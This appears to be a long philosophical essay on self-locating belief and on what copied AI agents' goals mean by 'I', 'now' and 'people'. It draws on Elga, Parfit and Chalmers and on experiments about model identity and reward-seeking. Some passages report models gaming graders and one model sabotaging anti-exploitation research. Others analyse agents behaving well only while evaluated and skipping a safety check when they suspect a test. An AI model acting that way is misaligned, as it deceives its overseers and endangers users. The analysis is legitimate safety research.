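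Dr. Evil might reply that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga compares him with O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't infer the time from this because he wouldn't remember the first waking at two either. In the same way, Dr. Evil would remember growing up as a young mastermind even if he were Dup.

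Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they share the same possible world and the individuals at their centers are in indistinguishable states. His principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. The Dublin and Singapore instances should therefore each give probability ½ to being in Dublin. The principle applies only within a single possible world, so you may still think it very unlikely that you live in a world where you are a brain in a vat, even though that would feel the same.

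To support the exact number, Elga adds a coin toss. A man called Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and that they will duplicate him however it lands. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, as it was the night before.
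2. Given that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss made no difference to the duplication.
3. Given only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". By claim 3, "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and by claim 1 they add up to 90%, so each is 45%. "Heads, and I am Al" is then 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". The total probability of being the duplicate is therefore 50%, the same as that of being Al.

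Elga defends claim 3, the controversial one, with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what is supposed in claim 3. According to Elga, he has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss since the night before, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. If he trusted his memories instead, he would be confident that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, however it actually landed and even though heads had only a 10% chance.

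This defense seems to assume the equal split that it should establish. Al went to sleep certain of who he was, and he wakes up in a situation where who he is depends on how the coin landed. Suppose that, before he takes into account that only one person woke, he gives probability a to being Al. His credence in heads should then be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This comes to 10% only when a is 0.5. If a is 0.9, for example, it comes to 50%. So someone who doubts the equal split has no reason to accept that Al should stay at 10%. Someone who finds claim 3 obvious without this defense can still use the rest of the argument.

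### Is one half the right number?

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends the equal split without using a coin toss. Two duplicate agents sit in indistinguishable rooms, R1 and R2. If each asks how confident it should be that it is in R1, any answer other than ½, such as 0.281, looks arbitrary. We can't favor either hypothesis for being simpler or explaining more, because both describe the same world, with one agent in each room.

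Builes also argues from disagreement. Suppose only the agent in R2 will soon be tortured, and you think you are probably in R1. Your twin has the same evidence and also thinks they are probably in R1, so each of you thinks the other will probably be tortured. Giving equal credence to being in R1 and being in R2 avoids this odd disagreement between two rational agents with the same evidence.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that someone who doesn't know which of two duplicates they are should treat the two possibilities alike, but does not accept that each has probability ½. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has that kind of reason to put a number on a claim about the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks that ignorance about which duplicate one is resembles ignorance about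 copper. We can represent it by giving both possibilities the same range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1, which still treats them alike.

This also gives Weatherson a way to resist claim 3. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears a party next door and learns that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She had a good reason to give the die a one in six chance of landing on 2, but she has no such reason for horse 2 winning, so the die result becomes uncertain for her too. Al's coin becomes uncertain in the same way once its result depends on who he is.

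Builes replies that ranges don't remove the arbitrariness, since there is no good reason to choose 0.4 to 0.6 over a slightly different range. The range from 0 to 1 is less arbitrary, but by the standard way of comparing ranges, an agent with that range would not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that it is in R1, which seems wrong.

Infinitely many duplicates cause a different problem. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil makes an endless series of numbered copies of a woman called Morgan. If Morgan gives every number equal credence, she must give each one a probability of 0, although she is certain to have some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities in an infinite list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Dr. Evil also makes the copies immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years and counts the wipes. Morgan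 wonders whether her serial number is at least as high as her count. Given any particular serial number, only finitely many counts are low enough and infinitely many are too high, so the probability is 0. Given any particular count, only finitely many serial numbers are too low, so the probability is 1.

Builes would rather give up countable additivity than the principle, but also offers a version limited to finitely many centers. That version covers any number of instances a company could run, although Weatherson maintains that the objection still arises when the infinities are merely potential.

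Weatherson also points out that Elga's principle depends on a disputed view of evidence. Some philosophers think people's evidence includes what they can perceive or know about their surroundings. On this view, an embodied person's evidence may include having hands, and a brain in a vat with the same experiences would lack that evidence. Builes therefore drops the requirement that the experiences be indistinguishable, and applies the principle to any two centers in one world that are compatible with the agent's evidence.

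Copies of a software agent can run at different times, so it matters whether those times count as parts of one world. Builes describes three duplicates, one in a room labeled "1" at an earlier time and two in rooms labeled "1" and "2" at a later time. Eternalists, who believe that past and future things exist, must divide their credence equally among all three, which gives a probability of ⅔ to being in a room labeled "1". Presentists, who believe that only present things exist, may instead split their credence evenly between the two times, which gives ¾. An agent who steps outside and sees a "2" would then have some evidence for eternalism. Builes accepts this result and thinks that indifference rules restricted to one time or one universe are as ad hoc as a rule restricted to one planet. A developer who wants the same instance to behave the same way whether eternalism or presentism is true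 may still prefer a restricted rule.

### One offer, two accounts

None of this determines what a copy should want. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize the balance of "my account". Its operator is about to copy it and give each copy, A and B, its own account. The agent has no reason to favor either account, so it counts both equally. After the copying, A gets an offer that would add 1 unit to A's account and take 10 from B's.

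| Whose point of view | If A refuses | If A accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The original, before the copying | 0 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Copy A, afterward | 0 | +1 |
| Copy B, afterward | 0 | −10 |

The original wants A to refuse, and A accepts. If B gets a matching offer, B accepts too, and each copy ends up 9 units down. Neither can avoid this by refusing alone, since A is 1 unit better off accepting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. (Some decision theories would have both refuse because they reason alike.)

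The original and A apply the same goal to the same world, but from different centers. Let U(w, i, t) be the total in the accounts of everyone who continues from individual i at time t in world w. Before the copying, A and B both continue from the original, so both accounts count. Afterward, only A continues from A, so only A's account counts.

The conflict doesn't come from ignorance either, because A may know that it is A and know every fact about both accounts. Ninan's two hikers likewise agreed about what the bear was doing and still acted differently.

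In fact, ignorance can prevent the conflict. Suppose the operator describes the offer as "A gains 1 and B loses 10" and asks a copy that doesn't yet know its own label. If the copy gives probability a to being A, its expected gain is

a × 1 − (1 − a) × 10 = 11a − 10.

With equal credence this is −4.5, half of the original's −9, so the copy refuses, as the original would want. It accepts only if its probability of being A is above 10/11, or about 91%, so learning that it is A would end its agreement with the original. A credence range from 0.4 to 0.6 also leads it to refuse, but a range from 0 to 1 doesn't settle what to do. If the operator instead says "you gain 1 and the other copy loses 10", the copy accepts without knowing its label.

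The original can foresee this. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that a selfish agent in this position has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before the copying. Here, that change would save 9 units if only A gets the offer and 18 if both copies do.

### Whom "me" could cover

The original counted both successors because we supposed that it did. The words "my account" allow at least three readings, which give A different instructions:

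| "My account" means the account of … | What A counts | A's response |
|---|---|---|
| this copy | A's account | accepts |
| every successor of the original | both accounts | refuses |
| whatever has the original's pattern | both, as long as A and B still match it | refuses, until B stops matching |

The "this copy" reading follows from the rule that "I" picks out the individual at the center. It also fits the logic of identity. A and B are two individuals, since one can stop while the other runs, so the original can't be identical to both. For software, physical continuity is a weak basis for saying that the copy on the old machine is the original. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation with a language model can jump between chips in different parts of the world.

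Derek Parfit's view of survival supports counting every successor. Parfit (1993) argues in *The indeterminacy of identity* that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, through links such as memory and intention, rather than identity. One person can have these links to two later people, so the original has reason to care about both A and B. But this doesn't by itself give A a reason to care about B, because they each continue from the original and not from each other. Parfit's view therefore explains why the original refuses the deal, but it doesn't give A a reason to refuse. For A to refuse, its goal must refer back to the agent that existed before the copying.

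Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, explores the possibility that identity might hold from one side but not the other. Whether or not it can, concern can easily be one-sided. The original may care about A's account even though A doesn't care what was in the original's.

On the third reading, "me" refers to a pattern that several instances can share, as many printed copies can contain the same novel. A and B start out as the same "me", but as they learn different things, someone has to specify how much an instance can change before it no longer has the pattern. If A changed past that limit and B did not, A's goal would cover B's account but not A's own. Few people who ask an agent to look after "its" account would intend this.

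If several copies count, we must also choose whether to add their accounts or average them. Either way A refuses the offer, since the total falls by 9 and the average by 4.5. But suppose the operator puts 5 units into the account of every new copy. An agent that adds accounts then has a reason to make as many copies as it can. Elga noticed a similar problem with belief. Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats with experiences like his own, each of which will be tortured if it surrenders. He would then be confident that he is one of them and so refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains that will be tortured if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

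### What the agent's own use of "I" can decide

Perhaps the agent's use of "I" already favors one reading. Ismael's *Me, Again* (2010) starts from Perry's imaginary Z-landers, who never travel or talk to outsiders. They forecast only "rain today", and everyone knows what to do. Once they begin to travel, they need to think of Z-land as one place among others and recognize places they return to. According to Ismael, "I" is different because people carry it from one thought to the next without first checking that both thoughts belong to the same self. They can do this without knowing what a self is. The connections among these thoughts determine what counts as the same self.

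This works for people because it's hard to make sense of somebody mistaking another person's "I" for their own. Software copies could make that mistake. If A and B keep their notes in one file and B writes "I have accepted the offer", A could read the note and conclude that it has accepted the offer itself. Like a Z-lander who has started to travel, a copied agent uses a word that caused no trouble while it could refer to only one thing. If Ismael's account applies to such agents, the engineers who decide which notes the copies share may also be deciding where one self ends and the other begins.

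In a legal discussion of the problem, Arbel and colleagues describe an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. They want to distinguish AI agents by their stable, coherent goals, so that penalties affect the agent that did the harm. This can't be the first step when a goal is about "me", because we have to know what the word covers before we can count the goals. A and B have competing goals if it covers only the copy that uses it, and a shared goal if it covers both.

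The article's own proposal is a corporation that humans own and AI agents run, with property in its own name. The agents in charge would have an incentive to share control only with agents that share their goals. They couldn't assume that their copies share those goals just because the weights are the same. But if the corporation held a single account and "my account" referred to that account, A would have nothing to gain at B's expense.

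### Does PQTI settle the choice?

Suppose A knows everything in Chalmers' base. It can work out from P when the operator made the copies, how closely they match and which machine each runs on. Q covers any experiences they have. A knows from the indexical truths that it is A and that the copying is over. It seems to know all there is to know, yet it may still ask whether B's account is one of "mine".

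In *Experiences, subjects, and conceptual schemes*, Parfit (1999) takes personal identity to consist in physical and psychological continuity, with no further soul or other simple substance. On this view, some questions about survival are only about how to describe facts we already have. PQTI contains those facts, so it leaves out nothing about what happened to the original. Someone who believes in souls would have to add truths about them to the base, because the "that's all" truth, T, would otherwise be false.

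But even if the copies knew the truth about souls, they wouldn't know from that what to pursue. If the original had a soul and it went to A, B would still have a goal about "my account" and would still need to know which account to fill.

An ideal reasoner can work out from PQTI whether B's account counts if the concept of "me" in A's goal settles cases of copying, the way a reader's concept of knowledge settles the case of Smith and the Ford. But an agent that has only ever run as a single instance with one account would have behaved the same way on all three readings, so its concept may leave copying open, as "house" did with the unheated porch. In that case, A can't find an answer by learning more.

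Somebody then has to choose a reading, and an agent's choice depends on whether we ask it before or after the copying. Before, the original would choose a reading that covers both successors, because this prevents the loss of 9 units. Afterward, A would choose the reading that covers only A, because A gains 1 unit that way. Neither is wrong about any fact in the base. A developer who wants the original's answer should therefore specify it before making the first copy, for example by having the goal cover the account of every instance that starts from a particular save.

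## What do language models mean by "I" and "now"?

A developer can specify in advance which copies of an agent its "me" refers to. But language models learned the word "I" largely from text people wrote about themselves. A chatbot may write "I can help with that" in thousands of conversations at once, and human usage doesn't determine what "I" refers to in them.

### Six candidates for "I"

Suppose Ana's heating agent is a language model that she can chat with. Her instance stops running tonight, a different instance talked to Ben this morning, and next month the company will switch to a new version of the model. *Models differ in identity propensities*, which reports two experiments on how models describe themselves, distinguishes six things that such a system could take itself to be. What Ana's instance can truthfully tell her depends on which one "I" refers to:

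| "I" refers to … | "I talked to Ben this morning" | "I will be in use tomorrow" | "I will be in use next year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| this instance | false | false | false |
| the weights | true | true | false |
| all the instances now running, as a group | true | true, if the group can change members | unclear |
| the character that users meet, or persona | true | true | true, if the new version has the same character |
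| the model family, across versions | true | true | true |
| the model plus Ana's notes and tools | false | true | true, if the notes carry over |

These are different choices of what to call "I", and Ana's instance may face the choice even if it knows which instance it is. People use the word loosely too. A driver who says "I'm parked on the roof" is talking about her car, but she isn't confusing herself with it. Whatever "I" refers to in conversation, the indexical truth in the scrutability base still has to be about the instance, since Ben's instance has the same weights, character and family.

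A language model's "I" arguably refers to the character the model plays. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to an AI assistant is then roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. On this account, "I" would naturally refer to the Assistant, much as "I" in a novel refers to the narrator and not the novelist. But *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether the later training also gives a model goals that don't belong to any character. If it does, the Assistant's statements about what "I" want could be sincere and still leave out some of what drives the system.

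"The character" can mean a role or one performance of it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for having welfare. AI safety researchers more often have the weights in mind. *The Pando Problem* suggests that they most commonly treat all conversations with one model as a single individual, for example when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

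Goals need not follow any of these boundaries. As Arbel and colleagues point out, a cluster of AI entities may share a goal, or its members may have competing goals. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* shows how training can bring this about. If one model plays the red, blue and green players in a game, and training rewards each color's moves only for that color's success, the three players have the same weights and read the same text, but red has no direct incentive to help green. If models from two companies take turns writing one answer, and their developers train both on its score, the models have different weights but a common reward. A reader of the post suggests a test based on behavior instead of training, namely whether one AI system cooperates with another roughly as it would with itself.

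### Which identity do models prefer?

The first experiment in *Models differ in identity propensities* covered 15 models from six companies. The researchers gave a model one of seven identities in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They told the model that they might switch its identity, and asked it to rate all seven options from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The options had letters instead of names and came in random order, and the model had to give its reasons before its ratings. These are the average ratings, leaving out those a model gave to the identity it already had:

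| Identity offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The weights | +0.59 |
| The character | +0.58 |
| The weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| A competent professional | −0.02 |
| A member of a research program run by several companies | −0.81 |
| A list of rules for behavior | −0.96 |
| The weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The contradictory text claimed, for example, that each instance is "fully you" and also that each is completely separate. Models cited such contradictions in their reasons. The researchers also argue that models respond to meaning rather than wording, since the two versions of the weights identity scored almost the same. That match is weak evidence by itself, because the character identity means something different and scored the same too. The low rating for the contradictory version is better evidence, since that version started from the same text.

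The second experiment tested 13 of the models on the six candidates from the first table and a minimal prompt that gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant. Under the minimal prompt, the character identity had an average rating of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 11 of the 13 models rated it highest. Ratings of the other identities varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 and the weights only 2.6. Grok 4.1 rated the character 4.82 and the instance 1.18. GPT-5.2 rated the instance higher than other models did, and gave the family and the group low ratings.

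But when the researchers assigned one of the six identities, models mostly kept it. They made the assigned identity their first choice 75 to 96% of the time and gave it average ratings of 4.49 to 4.96. With only the minimal prompt, they preferred to switch 84% of the time. Models with only the minimal prompt found the instance identity least attractive, but models that had been assigned it gave it an average rating of 4.95, almost the same as the character identity's 4.96. The clear exception was GPT-5.2, which never made the group identity its first choice, even when that was its assigned identity.

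The attractiveness of the offered identity in itself accounted for an estimated 22 to 55% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model, and the effects of the identity the model already had accounted for 15 to 55%. So the developer's training and a few paragraphs of instructions have about the same influence. Instructions also changed how much agency a model would attribute to itself, on a four-step scale from a mere mechanism to a person. Ratings fell by about 0.8 points for each step away from the level in the prompt.

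*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, which extends these experiments, found that models with a contradictory identity sometimes preferred to keep it even when they could switch to a coherent one. Older models often miss the contradictions, which might explain their preference, but a weaker form of it also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This makes it doubtful that a coherent identity is stable because the model has reflected on it and found that it fits. Models may keep an identity in large part because it is in their prompt.

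Training can also teach models what to say about their identity. Several developers encourage their models to describe themselves in hedged terms, and the researchers warn that such habits most influence answers to a single question with fixed options. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models newer than those tested, and the older and newer models in the experiments already differed. GPT-4o, for example, rated the group identity 3.36, the highest rating any model gave it, while the later GPT-5.2 rejected it.

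### From self-description to behavior

A model that gives "I am the character" five points has endorsed a description, but the rating doesn't show whether it would give up anything for other instances with the same character. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that how a prompt frames a model's identity can influence the model's behavior as well as its self-reports. Identity may therefore be a cause of behavior, though the effect of a framing in the prompt needn't reveal what the model aims at without that framing.

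*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews findings that language models rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Real differences in quality may explain part of this preference, but some of it remains after researchers control for quality, and it extends to other models of the same family. Models may favor text that is familiar to them, which would include text from closely related models. This explanation is simpler than loyalty to a family-wide "I". A model could show this bias without representing any of the text as its own, just as Perry could follow the trail of sugar without thinking of it as his.

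### Whose reward is "my reward"?

The scope of "I" matters most when the word is part of a goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The worry, as with AIXI, is that a model will learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a model's training. The task was to produce a random odd number, but stray data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

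To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favor. If the model used the style merely because it had read a lot about it, both copies would use it equally and the gap would be zero.

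Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. The method also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model.

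This is much better evidence about goals than a questionnaire, since it records what models do when their beliefs change. It doesn't reveal whose reward they are after. A program in the grader's favorite style earns a high score in the current episode, which would satisfy a model that cares only about this episode. It would equally satisfy one that wants high scores for every instance with its weights. We can write the two goals as follows:

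- Narrow: U(w, i, t) is the reward in i's current episode.
- Broad: U(w, i, t) is the total reward in the episodes of all instances with i's weights.

Suppose six instances of one model work on separate parts of a program, and each gets its own score. One of them can finish its part for a score of 0.9, or stop to repair a file that all six use, which lowers its score to 0.7 and raises each of the other five scores by 0.1. It should keep working under the narrow goal, since 0.9 is more than 0.7, but repair the file under the broad goal, since the others gain 0.5 in total and it loses only 0.2.

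The broad goal gives the same number for all six instances, so they don't conflict as A and B did over their accounts. It is still centered, though, because an instance of another company's model would add up different scores.

The broad goal is probably more dangerous than the narrow one, even though a helpful repair makes it sound better. Instances with the narrow goal have little reason to work together toward anything beyond their own episodes, whereas instances with the broad goal have a common interest in how people grade, train and use the model. An AI with the narrow goal would also be easier to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide, so that they have less reason to misbehave. Even an AI that wanted training to reinforce its behavior could be easy to satisfy, as long as it didn't mind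 whether the reinforced weights were the ones doing important work. The paper notes that a satisfied AI might try less hard, and that the method would stop being safe with systems vastly more powerful than people.

### Which goal would training produce?

Training may favor the broad goal even before reinforcement learning begins. Text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name, as if all its conversations belonged to one individual, and developers train the same character into every instance. If the model then learns to pursue "my reward", that phrase may already include reward from more than one conversation.

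Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect when episodes affect one another. The instance that repairs the shared file scores 0.7 instead of 0.9, so training makes that choice less likely. But if no instance can affect another's score, both goals lead to the same actions, and training doesn't reinforce one over the other. The same was true of the two goals about holding the button, as long as the agent knew its number.

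A model could also move between the two goals by changing its idea of itself while still caring about reward, so a fairly small amount of training might correct a broad goal. For the same reason, a model that left training with the narrow goal might later drift to the broad one, for instance after reading notes by other instances that treat all of them as "me". Selection is also a problem, because developers decide which models to release and only a model with the broad goal has a stake in that decision, so it has more reason to behave well while they decide.

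Alex Meinke, who worked with Højmark on the reward-seeking experiments, doubts that training favors the narrow goal as much as this suggests. Developers increasingly train agents on tasks too long for one context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Such an agent may hand parts of the task to other instances, or continue from a summary after its context fills up. According to Meinke, this training rewards agents for identifying with other instances of themselves, and it is currently much more common than training in which instances compete. Meinke also mentions a model that had learned to exploit its grading and then sabotaged research meant to prevent such exploitation, apparently so that future instances could get reward more easily.

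The argument from long tasks seems right about the context window, but it supports less than the broad goal. If all the helpers work toward one score, they belong to one episode in the sense that matters for training. An agent could learn to treat them all as "me" and still be indifferent to instances working on other tasks. The pressure Meinke describes would then produce an "I" that covers a team. The sabotage is more direct evidence for the broad goal, since the benefit would have gone to later episodes, though it comes from a single model with an unusual history. (Meinke describes that model's goal as partly non-indexical. But if it wanted reward for future instances *of itself*, an indexical remains.)

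The narrow goal seems somewhat more likely in models that reinforcement learning has pushed toward reward at all, especially if developers let episodes interact, but the margin is too small to rely on.

Researchers could test this more directly by adapting the contrastive method. One copy of a model would learn that a certain coding style lowers the score of the instance that uses it and raises the scores of other instances, and a second copy would learn the reverse. The second copy should use the style more if the model has the narrow goal, and the first should use it more if the model has the broad goal and the gain to other instances is large enough. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests a similar extension to test whether models want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The existing results fit both possibilities, although according to the post, current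 models probably just want to please the grader.

### What date does a model think it is?

The harder problem with "now" is how a model could know the time. Its weights don't change after training, however long it is in use. The training text contains many statements about what is happening "now", written in different years, and even the latest are out of date by the time the model reaches its users.

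A model without a clock can still make a sensible estimate of the date. Suppose its training text ends in January, its developer releases it six months later, and people use it for a year. If they use it equally throughout, the average conversation takes place 12 months after the text ends. Now suppose that only a quarter of the conversations happen in the first half of that year. If many of the conversations open with the same words, the instances in them can't tell their situations apart. Elga's principle then gives each conversation equal weight, and the average rises to 13.5 months. A model that assumes it is still January is making a mistake it could correct by reasoning alone.

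If we ask a model for the date and its system prompt contains it, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the prompt. If nothing in the input indicates the date, an exactly correct answer is luck, and a good answer is a range of dates that starts well after the training text ends. We would learn more by giving the model a task that depends on the date and seeing whether it looks for a clock first. Perry's professor knew when his meeting started but stayed in his office. Similarly, a model could have the right date in its prompt and fail to act on it, for example by recommending last year's software as the newest.

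### An hour of whose time?

A model with a clock can still measure time in two ways. Calendar time is what the clock shows. Model time counts only the model's own processing, so no model time passed during the 12 hours that the company paused Ben's instance. Model time also depends on what "I" refers to. When a thousand instances run for an hour, the model time is one hour if "I" refers to a single instance and a thousand hours if it refers to the weights they share.

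The difference between calendar time and model time matters for goals with a time limit, such as "maximize my reward over the next hour". Suppose the agent pauses halfway through the hour and resumes a week later. The limit has passed in calendar time, but half an hour remains in model time, so the agent still has a reason to care about what happened during the week if it affects that half hour.

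Training may not determine which kind of limit a model learns, or whether it learns one. If a grader counts only what happens within ten minutes of an action, training never directly rewards concern for anything later. But a model that also cared about next year could score just as well if that concern didn't change what it did in those ten minutes. So evidence that a model responds to its grader doesn't show how far ahead the model looks or how many instances it includes.

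The two limits can vary separately. A model might want reward for every instance with its weights, but only until midnight. It would then have no reason to accept less reward today for more next month. Another might care about a single instance for as long as that instance runs. Ana needs "from now on" to mean calendar time for the heating agent, because her house keeps cooling while the agent isn't running.

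## What do an agent's goals refer to if it may be in a simulation or a test?

The heating company will probably test a new agent before letting it control Ana's boiler. In a test, software can send made-up thermometer readings, and another language model can write Ana's messages. If the imitation is good enough, an instance in a test has the same weights and inputs as the instance that controls the real boiler. The question "Am I in a test?" is then much like the question "Where am I?" for the instances in Dublin and Singapore.

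### One world with many tests

Suppose the actual world contains one deployed instance of an agent, which controls a real boiler, and 99 instances in tests, and all 100 receive the same inputs. An instance that had a complete objective description of this world would still not know whether it was in a test.

An instance may also not know whether there are any tests. This is a different kind of ignorance, because an objective truth can remove it. Suppose the instance gives probability ½ to a world that contains only the deployed instance, and ½ to a world that also contains the 99 tests. Elga's indifference principle divides credence equally only within a world, so the probability of being in a test is ½ × 0.99 = 0.495. If the instance then learns that the tests exist, the probability rises to 0.99. (Some philosophers would also favor a world in proportion to how many individuals in it the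 thinker might be. The first figure would then be about 0.98.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to people in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). A future civilization might run many detailed simulations of its ancestors, and the simulated people would have experiences like ours. If there are N simulated people for each unsimulated person with such experiences, the simulated fraction is N / (N + 1). Bostrom argues that someone who knows this fraction, and has no evidence about which group they belong to, should use it as their probability of being simulated. With 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one, that probability is 99%.

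Because we don't know N, this step doesn't show that we are simulated. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that could run them run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The first two claims are about what the world contains, and the third is about our place in it.

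In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that we should not take seriously the possibility that we are now living in a simulation. One can agree about people and still take it seriously for AI agents. Bostrom's simulation argument has to assume that computers could run minds with experiences like ours and that somebody might run a great many of them. We don't need the first assumption to think that an agent may be in a test, because a tested instance is the same kind of program as a deployed one. We hardly need the second either, because developers routinely put agents in simulated surroundings. An agent in such a test resembles a brain in a vat more than one of Bostrom's simulated people, because only its surroundings are simulated.

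### What "water" refers to in a vat

Hilary Putnam, who came up with Twin Earth, also imagined brains that have spent their whole lives in a vat while a computer supplies all their inputs. He argued that such a brain could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat":

1. A word refers to a thing only if the people who use it have the right kind of causal connection to that thing.
2. The brain's word "vat" has no such connection to real vats. The brain uses it in response to patterns in the computer that produce the appearance of vats.
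3. So if the word refers to anything, it refers to those patterns.
4. The brain is in a real vat and not in one of those patterns. So "I am a brain in a vat", as the brain uses it, is false.

Chalmers uses the same view of reference in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2005) to argue that most ordinary beliefs of such a lifelong envatted brain are true. When the brain thinks "there is water in the glass", its word "water" refers to the digital stuff that has come out of taps and filled glasses throughout its life. That stuff is in the digital glass, so the belief is true. The brain doesn't know what water is ultimately made of, but neither did people before modern chemistry.

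On this view, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is a claim about what tables and water are made of, and it does not imply that there are no tables. Chalmers defends this view at length in *Reality+* (2022), and Godfrey-Smith quotes the book's thesis that "virtual reality is genuine reality".

Gaultier (2023), in a set of slides, doubts one of Chalmers' arguments for this view. He also suggests that if the argument works for ordinary beliefs, it makes the brain's beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality true as well, although the brain may still not know what that nature is. Similar ignorance matters for an agent's goals. An agent that has always lived in a simulation may be right, in its own sense of the words, that the people around it are safe. Its operator may care a great deal that these "people" are programs, and the agent can be right about their safety without knowing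 this.

"People" seems harder to satisfy than "water". A digital table counts as a table if it does what tables do in the simulation, but many philosophers would say that nothing is a person unless it has experiences. Q includes the truth about whether a simulated Ana has experiences. If she is only a character in messages that a language model writes, she may have none, in which case "people" refers to nobody in the agent's surroundings.

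### An agent that learned its words outside

Chalmers' argument applies to a brain that has *always* been in the vat, and language models have not. They learned "water" from text written by people who drank it. People can refer to things they have never come across, as when a reader refers to Laplace because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since his time. If a language model can acquire words in the same way, its "water" refers to H₂O and its "people" to human beings, whether an instance is deployed or being tested.

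An instance in a test would then be more like someone whose brain a scientist put in a vat last night than like a lifelong brain in a vat. When that person wakes up and thinks "there is water in the glass", "water" still refers to what she drank yesterday, so her belief is false. Likewise, an instance that thinks "Ana is cold" in a test may be wrong, because there is no Ana there.

If a robot controller has practiced only in simulated rooms, then by Chalmers' argument its concept of a box refers to digital boxes. But its developers want it to move real boxes once they install it in a real robot, so they need its concept to cover whatever plays the role of a box around the robot. The developers of a language model may instead want its concept of "people" to keep referring to human beings when its surroundings are simulated.

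Most AI agents learn from human text and then practice in artificial environments, which can include simulated users, files and websites. A goal concept such as "my user" could get its reference from the text, the practice, or both. If the agent never had to tell real users from simulated ones, its concept may leave open whether simulated users count, just as "my account" could leave open how it applies after copying.

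### Ninety-nine tests and one deployment

The choice of reading can reverse what an agent should do. Suppose the heating agent has the goal "do what is best for people" and can skip a slow safety check on the boiler. In each of the 99 tests, the simulated boiler has no fault, so skipping the check warms the house sooner, which is worth 1 to those around the agent. The real boiler has a fault, and skipping the check there is worth −50. The agent knows all this, but its inputs fit every test and the deployment equally well, so it gives each of the 100 centers a probability of 0.01.

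| "People" refers to … | Contribution of the tests | Contribution of the deployment | Expected value of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| whoever is around the agent, with simulated people counting equally | 0.99 × 1 | 0.01 × (−50) | +0.49 |
| people outside any simulation | 0.99 × 0 | 0.01 × (−50) | −0.50 |

If doing the check is worth 0, the agent should skip it under the first reading and do it under the second. The two rows have the same credences and the same effects of the action, and differ only in what "people" refers to.

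On an intermediate view, a simulated person counts for a fraction s of a real one. The expected value is then 0.99s − 0.5, which is positive only when s is above about 0.505. If "people" refers only to those around the agent who have experiences, and the simulated people have none, then s is 0 and the first and second readings give the same answer.

The two readings also differ on whether the agent could gain by finding out where it is. On the first, it could, because it would then skip the check only in tests, for an expected value of 0.99 instead of 0.49. On the second, it would gain nothing, because doing the check is already a best choice at every center. It would do the check at any probability of being in a test short of certainty.

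Unlike copies A and B, which conflict over their accounts, all 100 instances have the same inputs and will presumably make the same choice, so we can add up the results. If they all skip the check, the total is 99 − 50 = +49 on the first reading and −50 on the second.

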